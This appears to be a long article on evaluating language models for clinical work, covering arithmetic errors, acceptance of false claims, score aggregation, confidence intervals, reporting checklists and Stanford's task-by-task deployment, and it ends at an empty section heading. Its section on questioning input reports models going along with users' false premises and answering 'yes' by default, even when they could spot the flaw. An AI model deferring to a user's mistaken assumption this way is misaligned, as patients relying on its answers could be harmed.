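To add 147 and 255 on paper, a person starts on the right. Seven plus five is 12, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over. The tens are then 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, which gives 0 and another carry, and the hundreds are 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402. A language model writes the 4 first, before any of the digits that the 4 depends on.

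*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that models predict whether there will be a carry by looking only one digit to the right. In this example, the tens add up to 9, which produces no carry on its own, so this shortcut gives 3 as the first digit. It misses the carry from the units, two places away, which raises the tens to 10. Once the model has written the 3, the answer is wrong whatever digits follow.

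The shortcut fails more often when there are more numbers to add. With two numbers, the carry from the right is 0 or 1, so it matters only if the next column adds up to a number ending in 9. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3, so it matters if the column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9. For k numbers with random digits, and k no greater than 10, the next column alone fails to settle the carry in a share of cases equal to

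(k − 1) / 10

This is 10% when adding two numbers and 30% when adding four. Nurses who track a patient's daily fluid intake often have more than four amounts to add. Some models write up to three digits as one token, which makes short sums easier, but the same problem remains between tokens.

Division is difficult for a similar reason. For our patient, the Cockcroft–Gault formula gives 2,550 / 86.4 = 29.5. A model that answers directly has to start with a 2 or a 3, and that digit determines whether she falls below the enoxaparin threshold.

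Step-by-step reasoning helps because the model writes intermediate results that become part of its input, so it doesn't have to produce the final answer in one go. But it still produces each intermediate result in one go, so it can make an error at many points in a long calculation. If the model writes code instead, it only has to copy the numbers and the operation correctly, and the computer does the arithmetic.

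Models probably miscount table rows for a related reason. To answer "11" directly, a model must finish counting before it writes the first digit, while step-by-step reasoning lets it list the matching rows first. This would explain the gains at Mount Sinai, though the team did not examine what happened inside the models.

### How much variation a correct answer allows

A physician could choose from dozens of acceptable ways to tell our patient that her kidneys are working less well. Several words would do at most points in the sentence, so an unusual choice rarely matters. But her kidney function in mL/min has only one correct value, and a single wrong digit can spoil it. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* explains its results similarly, arguing that free-text tasks draw on models' strength in language, while structured tasks require specialised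 knowledge and logical inference.

The idea is plausible but hard to test, because tasks that allow many correct answers are usually also scored leniently, and either could explain a high score. A proper test would keep the question and the grading the same and change only how exact the answer had to be.

The code results at Mount Sinai offer some indirect support. Many different programs return the same correct count, so a model that writes code has many possible right answers instead of one. The JSON structure around the program allowed almost no variation, and Llama 3.3 failed to produce it correctly, but that may be because it had too little training on the format.

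The number of plausible wrong answers also matters. Warner and colleagues compared models' scores on two versions of an exam, one with four options per question and one with an additional wrong option. Some models, especially small ones, scored considerably lower with five options. Guessing explains little of the drop, because a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70% with four options and 68% with five. The team had also shuffled the options, so their order may have contributed.

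A message to a patient can be warm or brief, but the facts in it, such as the dose, have to be right. A draft therefore contains several small tasks of the kind that models do worst, and a high average score for drafting can hide this.

### How common the task was in training

Bedi and colleagues suggest in the MedHELM paper that models do worse at administrative tasks because hospital workflows use "data not seen during training". The web has plenty of health advice, letters and textbook explanations, while billing records and clinic schedules are mostly private. But they offer this only as a possibility, and their tests don't measure how often any task appeared in the training text. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check.

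The results on the emergency department tables are partial evidence against this explanation. GPT-4o answered half of the filtering questions correctly without writing code and nearly all of them when it wrote code. The data were equally unfamiliar both times, so unfamiliar data can't have been the main obstacle. But Python programs are very common in training text, so writing code may have turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

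Comparing models before and after further training is more informative. Baichuan M3 is a version of Qwen3 235B with extra medical training. In Medmarks, it had a higher win rate than Qwen3 235B on free-text tasks (0.568 against 0.516) but a marginally lower one on tasks with checkable answers (0.598 against 0.603). Medical training raised the win rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B on checkable tasks from 0.461 to 0.502. Training can therefore improve performance on one kind of task much more than on another.

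None of this shows that a shortage of administrative text causes the poor results in administration. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model, one with hospital billing records and one without, and compare them on new patients.

### Whether the model questions what it is given

Putting information in the input means the model has to recall less, but it also exposes the model to any mistakes in that information. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested how well models spot such mistakes. Physicians inserted false recommendations into real discharge notes, one per note. The researchers also used 140 false health claims from online forums and a set of invented cases.

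A study summarised in HealthManagement's *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation* covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or made-up information, but models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of these prompts, and in close to half when it was in a discharge note. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models did not flag the advice.

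#### Does an official style make a claim more convincing?

Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the difference to how authoritative the source appears. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, believes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

The comparison between notes and forums doesn't prove this, because the two contained different false claims. The forum posts included advice to insert garlic into the rectum, while one discharge note told the patient to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test, which is much easier to believe. A discharge note also surrounds the false sentence with a lot of accurate text, so some models may have overlooked it.

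The researchers also ran a better test, presenting the same claim in different ways, and found that wording affected acceptance. Acceptance rose when the prompt appealed to an authority and fell to about one in eight when it appealed to popular opinion. Most of the ten styles of argument lowered acceptance, perhaps because an obviously bad argument served as a warning.

Model size also made a large difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. The largest current models may well do even better.

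These figures measure how often models fail to flag a false claim when asked to look for one. Summarising is a different task, and a faithful summary of the note should include the advice about milk. If a hospital also wants the software to flag doubtful advice, it has to request and test that separately.

#### Knowing the answer and going along with the question

A model can also accept a false premise that it has the knowledge to reject. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models did not reliably resist illogical medical requests, even when they could identify the flaw. A good score on a knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct a mistaken user.

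Some models also tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o mini correctly answered 56.3% of questions drawn from written guidelines, but only 31.6% of those to which the answer was "no", which is worse than random guessing between "yes" and "no". For example, it answered that dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, gave extra benefit to patients with neck pain who were already having physical therapy, although the guideline found no added benefit.

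Newer models often notice a false assumption but give the correction too little space. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. A model might, for example, warn a patient against a dangerous diet and then explain at length what to monitor while following it. Ten answers are too few to give a reliable percentage, but the problem matters for drafting. If our patient asks how best to take ibuprofen, a reply that briefly advises against it and then gives detailed instructions could do as much harm as one with no warning.

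### Whether reasoning models narrow the gaps

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer. If this helped most where models are weakest, the gaps between tasks would shrink.

The two reasoning models in MedHELM, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, had the best overall results but no smaller gaps. The difference between their best and worst categories was 0.28 and 0.24. For the other seven models it ranged from 0.19 to 0.28, with an average of 0.22. The three hardest benchmarks give a clearer idea of what reasoning improves:

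| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculation | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Database queries | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Billing codes | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Reasoning models did much better than other models on calculation, which consists of steps that a model can write out. They had no advantage on billing codes or database queries. A likely reason is that reasoning can't supply a code the model doesn't know, and one wrong detail about how the database is organised can make a query fail. With only two models, the evidence isn't conclusive.

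At Mount Sinai, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap between counting and filtering for GPT-4o but reversed and widened it for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o was 19 points better at counting when it answered directly, but almost as good at filtering when it reasoned. Llama 3.3 went from 5 points better at counting to 15 points better at filtering.

Reasoning can lower a model's scores on tasks that mainly involve reading. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested step-by-step prompts with 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks. Scores fell substantially for weaker models but held up fairly well for stronger ones. A hospital that uses a small model might therefore turn reasoning on for counting and off for extracting facts.

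Results for somewhat newer models suggest that reasoning generally improves performance. Warner and colleagues found that OpenAI's open gpt-oss models improved on nearly every test when they reasoned for longer. One of the two exceptions was a test of whether a model recognises that none of the listed answers is right. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, reasoning models beat their general-purpose counterparts at diagnosis and analysing records, but every model tested remained highly vulnerable to requests for medical disinformation.

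Reasoning raises most scores and can close a gap caused by having to do many small steps at once. The evidence that it helps when a model lacks knowledge or is given false input is much weaker. These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may have smaller gaps.

### The four tasks and the five causes

In this table, the entries on training text are guesses. The entries on variation are based mainly on argument, and the others have at least some experimental support.

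| Possible cause | Retrieval | Summarisation | Calculation | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the input or recalled | In the input, if the software has loaded the right page | In the input, if the software has loaded the right notes | Patient's values in the input; formula often recalled | Patient's facts in the input; general advice often recalled |
| Items to track at once | One for a single value, many for a change over time | Many, from several notes | Several values, or many rows in a count | Few in a short reply, many in a discharge summary |
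| Variation a correct answer allows | Almost none for a value or date | Much in wording, little in facts | Almost none | Much in wording and tone, none in a dose |
| How common in training text | Questions about a short text probably common, long records rare | Summaries of articles probably common, of hospital records rare | Formulas probably common, worked cases from real records rare | Letters and advice probably common, internal hospital forms rare |
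| Effect of not questioning the input | The model reports a wrong entry as fact | The summary repeats a false statement and still counts as faithful | A wrong value gives a precise but wrong result | The reply accepts a patient's false assumption |

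## Reporting results task by task instead of as one accuracy figure

OpenAI's o3-mini scores 0.76 on average across MedHELM's five categories, and DeepSeek R1 scores 0.75. The category scores in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* show where the two differ, but a hospital that saw only the averages might treat the models as interchangeable.

| Category | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
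|---|---|---|
| Administration | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Decision support | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Note generation | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Research assistance | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Patient communication | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Each model does better than the other on some tasks, and their mean scores don't show how weak both are at administration. Suppose an office spends 80% of its time on administration and 20% on writing to patients. o3-mini's weighted score would be 0.8 × 0.61 + 0.2 × 0.84, or 0.66, which is 0.10 below its mean. DeepSeek R1 would score 0.67, putting it ahead of o3-mini even though its mean is lower, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to base a choice on.

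### Ways of combining task scores

The next table summarises the same answers from the same two models in six ways. The averages over cases are calculated from the published benchmark scores and case counts.

| Summary | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-average over 5 categories | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Macro-average over 37 benchmarks | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Average over about 24,000 cases | 0.73 | 0.70 |
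| Usage-weighted average for the office above | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Lowest category | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Gap between best and worst category | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The macro-average suits broad comparisons because a large test can't outweigh a small one. But the weights depend on the unit chosen for averaging. Decision support, with 12 of the 37 benchmarks, gets 32% of the weight in an average over benchmarks and 20% in an average over categories.

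An average over cases makes sense when the cases are a random sample of a hospital's work. In a test suite, the number of cases often depends more on convenience. Bedi and colleagues capped the larger datasets at roughly 1,000 cases to save computing time. On the five administration tests, o3-mini's macro-average, which weights each test equally, is 0.61, but its average over cases is 0.56. The average over cases is lower because o3-mini's best result, 0.90 on referrals to a particular clinic, comes from a test with 326 cases, while the other four tests have 1,000 each.

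A usage-weighted average multiplies each task's score by the task's share of the work, so it comes closest to what users will typically experience. The weights depend on the usage log, however, and the Brussels hospital's log had no category for calculation, so weights taken from it would ignore that task. The average can also hide poor performance on tasks that are rare but dangerous. If a model scores 0.95 on retrieval and 0.35 on calculation, and 95% of requests are for retrieval and the rest for calculation, its usage-weighted score is 0.92 even though it gets most calculations wrong.

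The lowest score is useful to a hospital that can't control what staff ask the model to do, but it depends heavily on how finely the tasks are divided. o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 have the same lowest category score, but their lowest benchmark scores are 0.24 (for billing codes) and 0.08 (for database queries) respectively. The lowest of many scores also tends to be a little too low, because a test on which the model scored badly by chance is more likely to be the lowest.

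The spread between a model's scores on different tasks shows whether its mean score describes its performance on any of them. A small spread does not mean that the model performs well. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the smallest gap between categories of the nine models, at 0.19, because it is fairly weak in all of them, and it also has the lowest mean.

#### Scores on different scales

A score of 0.80 doesn't mean the same thing on a task graded by a jury as on one scored by exact match, yet all these averages count the two equally. Jury scores also depend on how grades are converted. A grade of 3.4 out of 5 becomes 0.60 if the lowest grade, 1, counts as zero, but 0.68 if the grade is divided by 5. Switching from the first method to the second would raise a typical model's MedHELM average by just over 0.01, about the gap between o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, without any change in the model's answers.

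*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a systematic review of 247 studies, summarises results only within groups of similar measures. A hospital could do the same, or ask clinicians a question that applies to every task, such as whether they would have used the output without correcting it.

### How precise a task score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If each answer is right or wrong, p is the share that are right and n is the number of questions, the standard error is

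√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% confidence interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On three MedHELM tests of very different sizes, o3-mini scored 0.90.

| Test | Cases | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching patients to clinical trials | 86 | 0.032 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Referral to a particular clinic | 326 | 0.017 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Spotting made-up answers | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.88–0.92 |

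Halving the width of the confidence interval around a task's accuracy score takes four times as many cases. The normal-approximation formula for this interval is unreliable for scores near 0 or 1. For a perfect score, it gives an interval of zero width, however few cases were tested. Other formulas, such as Wilson's, work better for such scores.

#### Several questions about one patient

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose a hospital asks ten questions about each of 30 patients and the model gets 80% of the 300 right. The formula gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.85. But if the software failed to load our 80-year-old patient's old notes, the model may fail on all ten questions about her. In the extreme case, where each patient's answers are either all right or all wrong, the hospital has only 30 independent observations, and the interval is 0.66 to 0.94.

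Most tests fall in between. Miller calculates a clustered standard error to find out where. The calculation takes every pair of questions about the same patient and multiplies the two scores' differences from the mean. If the answers tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive, and adding them makes the standard error larger. On three general tests with related questions, the clustered standard error was 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the simple one. BRIE, the Stanford test of record search, has 508 questions about 68 patients, so its scores may be less precise than scores from 508 unrelated questions.

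#### Repeated runs

*evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Running each question K times and averaging the results reduces this noise. If V is the variance between questions and W is the average variance between runs of the same question, the variance of the overall score is

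(V + W/K) / n

Running a model more times on each question reduces only the variance between its answers to the same question. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so after a few runs it is better to add patients. It is also a mistake to treat five answers to each of 100 questions as 500 independent answers.

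Repeating a test reduces noise but costs money. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running one model through MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850, so five runs could cost more than $9,000. Lowering the temperature also reduces noise, but Miller advises against doing it for that purpose because it can change the score. In one of his examples, a model that gets two-thirds of true-or-false questions right at its normal temperature gets three-quarters right at zero, because it then always gives its more likely answer. A hospital should therefore test a model at the temperature its staff will use.

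Since a steady average can hide changes on individual cases, a report should also give the share of cases with the same result in every run.

#### Comparing two models

Two models given the same test usually do badly on the same questions, so comparing them case by case gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose one model scores 0.80 and another 0.74 on the same 300 cases. If an analyst ignores the overlap, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.13, so the models might be equally good. If the analyst compares them case by case and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.11, and the first model is probably better. This comparison requires the result for each case, which is a good reason to ask suppliers for those results as well as a summary.

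Bedi and colleagues calculated the smallest difference that each MedHELM benchmark could reliably detect, and they conclude that the differences between models are meaningful. Their calculation accounts for uncertainty from the choice of cases but not from the choice of tasks. Based on the choice of cases alone, o3-mini's score of 0.61 for administration has a margin of about 0.01 either way. Treating the five administrative benchmarks as a random sample of all administrative tasks widens the interval to between 0.29 and 0.92. This range is only a rough guide because the benchmarks are not a random sample, but five are clearly too few to describe administration as a whole.

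### Errors by type, severity and distribution

Two models might each make 50 errors in 100 summaries, an average of 0.5 per summary. If the first makes one error in each of 50 summaries, a physician has to correct half of them. If the second makes ten errors in each of five summaries, the other 95 have no errors, and the hospital can look for what those five have in common, such as very long stays. A report should therefore give the share of outputs with no errors, one error and several errors as well as the mean.

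Clinicians catch some types of error, such as unsupported additions, far more often than others, such as wrongly expanded abbreviations. Drafts from two models can therefore contain the same number of errors before review but very different numbers when signed.

Reports need to count errors by severity, because the size of an error is a poor guide to its harm, as the wrong estimates of our patient's kidney function showed. Average harm scores can also mislead. On a scale from 0 to 7, a mean of 0.07 over 100 outputs could come from seven trivial errors scored 1 or from one error scored 7. Listing the number of errors at each level avoids this problem.

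### A results table for one model

The following table reports invented results for one assistant on three tasks.

| | Finding the latest creatinine | Calculating kidney function | Summarising a hospital stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | The hospital's own records | The same records | The hospital's own records |
| Cases | 300, one per patient | 300, one per patient | 100, one per patient |
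| Scoring method | Exact match on value and date | Within 1% of a pharmacist's result | Two clinicians look for important errors |
| Share correct (95% interval) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) |
| Baseline | Database query: 0.99 | Ordinary calculator, used by a nurse: 0.98 | Clinicians' own summaries: 0.82 |
| Error types | 6 outdated values, 3 false "not documented" | 22 old creatinine values, 14 wrong formulas | 11 summaries with omissions, 4 with unsupported claims |
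| Harm | 2 could delay treatment | 13 would change a dose | 3 could cause lasting harm |
| Same result in all five runs | 98% | 90% | 72% |
| Model version | 2.1, October 2026 | 2.1, October 2026 | 2.1, October 2026 |
| Tools allowed | Search of the whole record | Search, no calculator | None; receives the 20 latest notes |

The mean of the three scores, 0.90, would be a poor basis for any decision here. The assistant scores highest on the task where the hospital needs it least, because an ordinary database query finds the latest creatinine more reliably. It scores lowest on summaries, but it summarises about as well as the clinicians. Its calculation result is worse than the baseline, but the last row suggests that giving it a calculator would be an easy way to improve this.

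Without the baseline row, a reader would probably draw the opposite conclusions. Baseline comparisons are often missing or hard to use. Bedi and colleagues list human results for several benchmarks but warn that the underlying studies differ too much for direct comparison. They also leave out specialised software, which can be far better than a general model, as it was in Lausanne at finding personal data.

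The rows for version and tools are just as necessary, because the same model can calculate far better with tested programs than without them.

### What reporting guidelines require

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 sub-items for authors to report. Thirty-two of the sub-items apply to every study, and the others depend on the study's design or task. The guideline covers nine kinds of task, including retrieval, summarisation, document generation and classification.

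Authors must name the task in the title, give the model's version, and explain how they compared the model with people or other models. If people judged the output, authors must also report who the judges were and how well they agreed. Studies of retrieval, summarisation and document generation must include the types of error. Studies of summaries must also describe any processing of the source text, so that readers can see, for example, whether the software dropped older notes.

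The checklist still allows uninformative averages. Gallifant and colleagues emphasise task-specific reporting, but no item requires authors who tested several tasks to report each result separately. The checklist has no category for calculation. It mentions statistical uncertainty only as a topic for the discussion of limitations, and no item requires a confidence interval. The item on error types doesn't cover classification, so a study that sorts patients into risk groups could report only the share classified correctly.

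*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) is a newer, stricter checklist for a single task, medical summarisation. It proposes 24 items. Researchers who combine several measures must explain how, for instance by using a weighted average or the lowest component score. They must also give 95% intervals where possible, and report how often hallucinations occur and what clinical effect they could have. Everyone who wrote the checklist works at one research centre in Moscow, and it is too early to know whether others will adopt it.

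Some recent studies already define their tasks carefully. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* divides one application into seven tasks, such as finding textual errors and spotting conclusions that contradict the findings. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* gives its TRIPOD-LLM design category and states that the researchers did not test the models in a real workflow.

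A reporting checklist can make authors describe what they did without making them do more testing. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* followed the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and named its three models precisely, but it put each of 40 questions to each model only once. Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether a parent who asked again would get the same answer.

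### What studies report in practice

Bedi and colleagues designed MedHELM partly in response to an earlier systematic review in *JAMA*, which covered 519 studies up to February 2024. Only 5% of those studies used data from real patient care. About 95% measured accuracy and about 1% measured uncertainty. Almost half tested medical knowledge, for example with exam questions. Four studies looked at writing clinical notes and one at assigning billing codes.

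More recent reviews find some of the same gaps. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) examined 78 studies published up to April 2026. Nine took place in real clinical work, and only four concerned administration. This review and the earlier one selected studies differently, so the rise from 5% to 11% isn't evidence of a trend.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5% had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and the share varied by task: 5 of 54 papers (9%) on summarising medical conversations, but 9 of 835 (1%) on answering medical questions. A hospital may therefore have decent evidence for one use of a model and almost none for another.

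The evidence is also increasingly out of date. The newest model named in a paper was on average four months old at publication in early 2023, and 18 months old by mid-2026. Randomised trials were further behind than most other studies, and 62% of them tested a model family that its developer no longer updated. Trials that named a family still under development were no further behind than other studies of such families, which suggests that researchers could have chosen newer models and that slow research may not be the main reason for the lag. However, there were only 22 such trials, so this comparison could have missed a modest delay.

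Of the papers that named a model, 68% also gave its version or similar details. This share rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026, and was 50% among randomised trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues' program searched only titles and abstracts, and a trial may well give the version in its methods section. Their conclusion that half of the randomised evidence cannot be traced to a definite version therefore goes too far.

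Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the abstracts of 246 radiology studies published up to December 2024 and found even less detail, though in older papers and with a stricter definition. In their review, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, only 28% of the studies gave the exact model version, 23% stated how many times the researchers had asked each question, and 19% compared the model with human readers. Of the 51 studies that repeated their questions, 28 analysed how well the answers agreed.

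Suh and colleagues found little improvement after TRIPOD-LLM appeared online in July 2024. The share of studies that published their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. But their search ended five months after the guideline appeared, and many researchers had probably finished their work before they could have read it. Khoruzhaya and colleagues report that 98% of 216 studies of medical summaries cited no reporting standard, but many of those studies also predate such standards. These results don't show that guidelines fail, because most of the existing literature was written without them.

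### When a single figure is useful

A hospital that compares nine models on 37 benchmarks has 333 scores and may have to choose one model to buy. Someone will combine those scores, if only in their head, and a written formula at least lets colleagues check the weights. If the hospital fixes the formula in advance, a supplier can't win by advertising only the tasks its model does best. An average also helps track progress over the years, because chance errors on individual tests partly cancel out.

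These arguments are good when the models' scores are far apart. In MedHELM, o3-mini beats Gemini 1.5 Pro in all five categories, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But the ranking of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 depends on the weights. DeepSeek R1 ranks higher only if the weight of patient communication is greater than the weight of research assistance plus 1.4 times the weight of decision support. A buyer who sees only the average is relying on weights that someone else chose.

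The figure used to track progress should be an average score on a fixed set of tests. MedHELM's win rate is less suitable because a model's rate falls when a stronger model joins the comparison. It also counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.40, and it gives o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 the same 0.66.

A general ranking is a weaker guide to medical work, though the evidence is less dramatic than it looks. Bedi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, to the 44th on MedHELM. Most of that drop arises because LM Arena ranked it among 224 models and MedHELM among only nine, all of them strong. Among the six models they compare, it fell from fourth place to sixth, while o3-mini rose from fifth to second. These smaller changes could still affect which model a buyer chooses.

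A hospital can have most of the benefits of a single figure without the main risk, which is that a high score for writing letters makes up for unsafe dose calculations. It would choose each task's weight in the average before seeing any results, set a minimum score for each task it plans to use the model for, and report the task scores beside the average.

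## Using task-level results to decide on deployment

Broad categories such as summarisation are a poor basis for deciding which tasks a hospital should allow a model to do. When Stanford Health Care tested two kinds of model-written summary, about two-thirds of one kind were usable but only one-eighth of the other.

Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report both figures for ChatEHR, a system that connects language models to Stanford's patient records. It has two modes. In an automation, staff fix the prompt and the type of data in advance, and the software performs the same task on many records. In the chat interface, a clinician opens one patient's record and can ask anything. The hospital can test an automation before using it, but it can't know in advance what clinicians will ask in a chat.

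### Automations with a fixed task

Stanford runs seven automations, including one that looks for patients who may qualify for hospice care and another that looks for surgical site infections. For each automation, the team builds a test set from real patients, with the relevant part of the record, the prompt and the answers clinicians settled on. They rerun the test whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model, and use the result to decide whether to switch models.

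The team also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' data and compares it with the original. This can reveal that the software has stopped loading a certain type of document, a fault unrelated to the model. When clinicians agree or disagree with an answer during their work, their verdict becomes a new test case.

The standard for a good result depends on the automation. Clinicians gave positive feedback on 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated. For infections, the team expects reviewers to confirm only about 10% of flagged cases, because the automation flags cases broadly and a trained reviewer dismisses the false alarms. Requiring 80% agreement from every automation would therefore rule out a useful screening tool.

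Such agreement rates cover only the patients the software flagged. Clinicians don't rate the patients it missed, so the hospital needs the labelled test set to find out how many there are.

### Open chat

Before releasing the chat interface, the team tested summarisation, the task they expected to be most common. They ran 447 summaries from a month of pilot conversations through a checker adapted from VeriFact. The checker found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. Executives saw the findings in August 2025, and in September the hospital opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video. Shah and colleagues don't name an error rate that would have stopped the release.

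After the launch, the team used a model to rewrite each logged request as a short description, such as "Generate discharge summaries", and software to group similar descriptions into 849 tasks. Producing summaries accounted for 30.3% of requests, and reviewing the record, for instance to check for recent chemotherapy, for 27.6%. These shares are approximate, because two clinicians who checked 100 of the requests agreed with the sorting only 73.5% of the time on average.

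Ten of the twenty most common tasks matched an entry on MedHELM's list of 121. The other ten may still resemble listed tasks, because the team accepted only very close matches. "Review cardiology history", for example, has no exact equivalent on the list. Even so, a hospital that tested only the listed tasks would have no direct results for half of its staff's most common requests.

Shah and colleagues report over 23,000 sessions in the first three months, but they are probably counting responses, since elsewhere they give 16,427 conversations containing 23,633 responses.

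#### Errors in the summaries

In a 10% sample of those conversations, 719 summaries had an average of 2.33 unsupported claims (0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies). Half of the summaries had one or none, so the other half must have averaged at least (2.33 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 3.66. The errors therefore cluster in some of the summaries, since only about 32% would have had one or none if the errors had fallen at random.

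The error count depends on the checker, and the paper doesn't report how often clinicians agreed with this version of it. Like other checkers that require literal support, it may flag sound inferences. It also doesn't check for omissions. The checker graded each summary's potential for harm on five levels, but the paper doesn't report those grades, which would be more useful than the error count for deciding on deployment.

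#### Ratings from users

Users could give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. These are the results for the five most common tasks:

| Task | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Summarise the patient's clinical history | 72.6% |
| Review cancer history | 74.2% |
| Review heart history | 80.0% |
| Write notes for a multidisciplinary team | 91.7% |
| Identify barriers to discharge | 95.6% |

Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and the paper doesn't report the number of ratings for each task, so a figure of 91.7% could come from 11 positive ratings out of 12. Ratings also varied with the wording of the request. When users asked for a "summary" of a patient's history, 67.3% of ratings were positive, compared with 77.3% when they asked for the same thing as a question.

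Across all tasks, two-thirds of the feedback was positive, a lower share than for any of the five most common tasks. The less common tasks, which a hospital is least likely to have tested, must therefore have received a lower share of positive feedback on average.

A thumbs up shows that the user was satisfied, not that the answer was right or complete.

### Two pilots with the same label

The two summary pilots took place in 2024, before Stanford built its automations. In the first, a model prepared summaries for 29 patients of three physicians at an ear, nose and throat clinic. It condensed a year of notes into the symptoms, medications, imaging results and reason for referral. About two-thirds of the summaries were usable.

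In the second pilot, a model drafted summaries of a nurse's shift from the measurements, medications and observations staff had charted. Six nurses judged whether the drafts were correct, complete, concise and safe. One-eighth of the drafts were usable, and the team concluded that the prompt and the choice of data needed much more work.

Both tasks are summarisation, and a model's average score for summaries would not have predicted the gap between them. The difference in input is a likely reason. Physicians have already explained in their notes what happened and why, so the model mainly has to shorten the text. A nurse's chart consists largely of separate values, so the model has to identify which change in blood pressure matters to the next shift.

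The pilots were small, and "usable" may have meant different things to the physicians and the nurses. But even a much smaller gap would have justified different decisions. A hospital that approved "summarisation" based on the clinic's results would have given its nurses a tool that failed seven times out of eight.

### A procedure for deciding task by task

Stanford's experience and the error patterns in earlier sections suggest the following steps:

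1. Name the task narrowly, including the data, the user and what happens to the output. "Summarise a year of notes for a first clinic visit" is narrow enough to test, but "summarise" is not.
2. Test it on the hospital's own records, with the same model version, prompt and search that staff will use.
3. Before seeing the results, set the highest acceptable error rate, based on how much harm an error could do and how easily the user would notice it.
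4. Send every calculation to a tested program, and let the model only find the inputs.
5. Check samples of the output during use, and repeat the full test after any change to the model or the record system.
6. Withdraw the task if results fall below the limit.

#### Setting the limit

The formula for drafts can be turned round to give a limit. Suppose a hospital will tolerate a serious, unnoticed error in at most a share t of the outputs its staff rely on. If users miss a share m of serious errors, the model's own rate of serious errors must be no higher than

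t / m

If t, the tolerated rate of uncaught errors, is 1%, the model's error rate can be at most 5% for a task in which users miss 20% of errors, and about 1.4% for one in which they miss 70%. Linking each statement to its source could lower m, the share of errors users miss, which would let the hospital accept a less accurate model. A hospital can estimate m by planting errors in simulated outputs and counting how many its staff miss. The error rate of current practice is a natural upper limit for t.

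The lower the serious error rate a hospital is willing to accept, the more cases it needs to test. If a test of n independent cases finds no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. It would need about 60 cases without a serious error to show that the rate is under 5%, and about 210 to show that it is under 1.4%. The 29-patient pilot could not have shown either, even if every summary had been perfect.

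#### Monitoring and withdrawal

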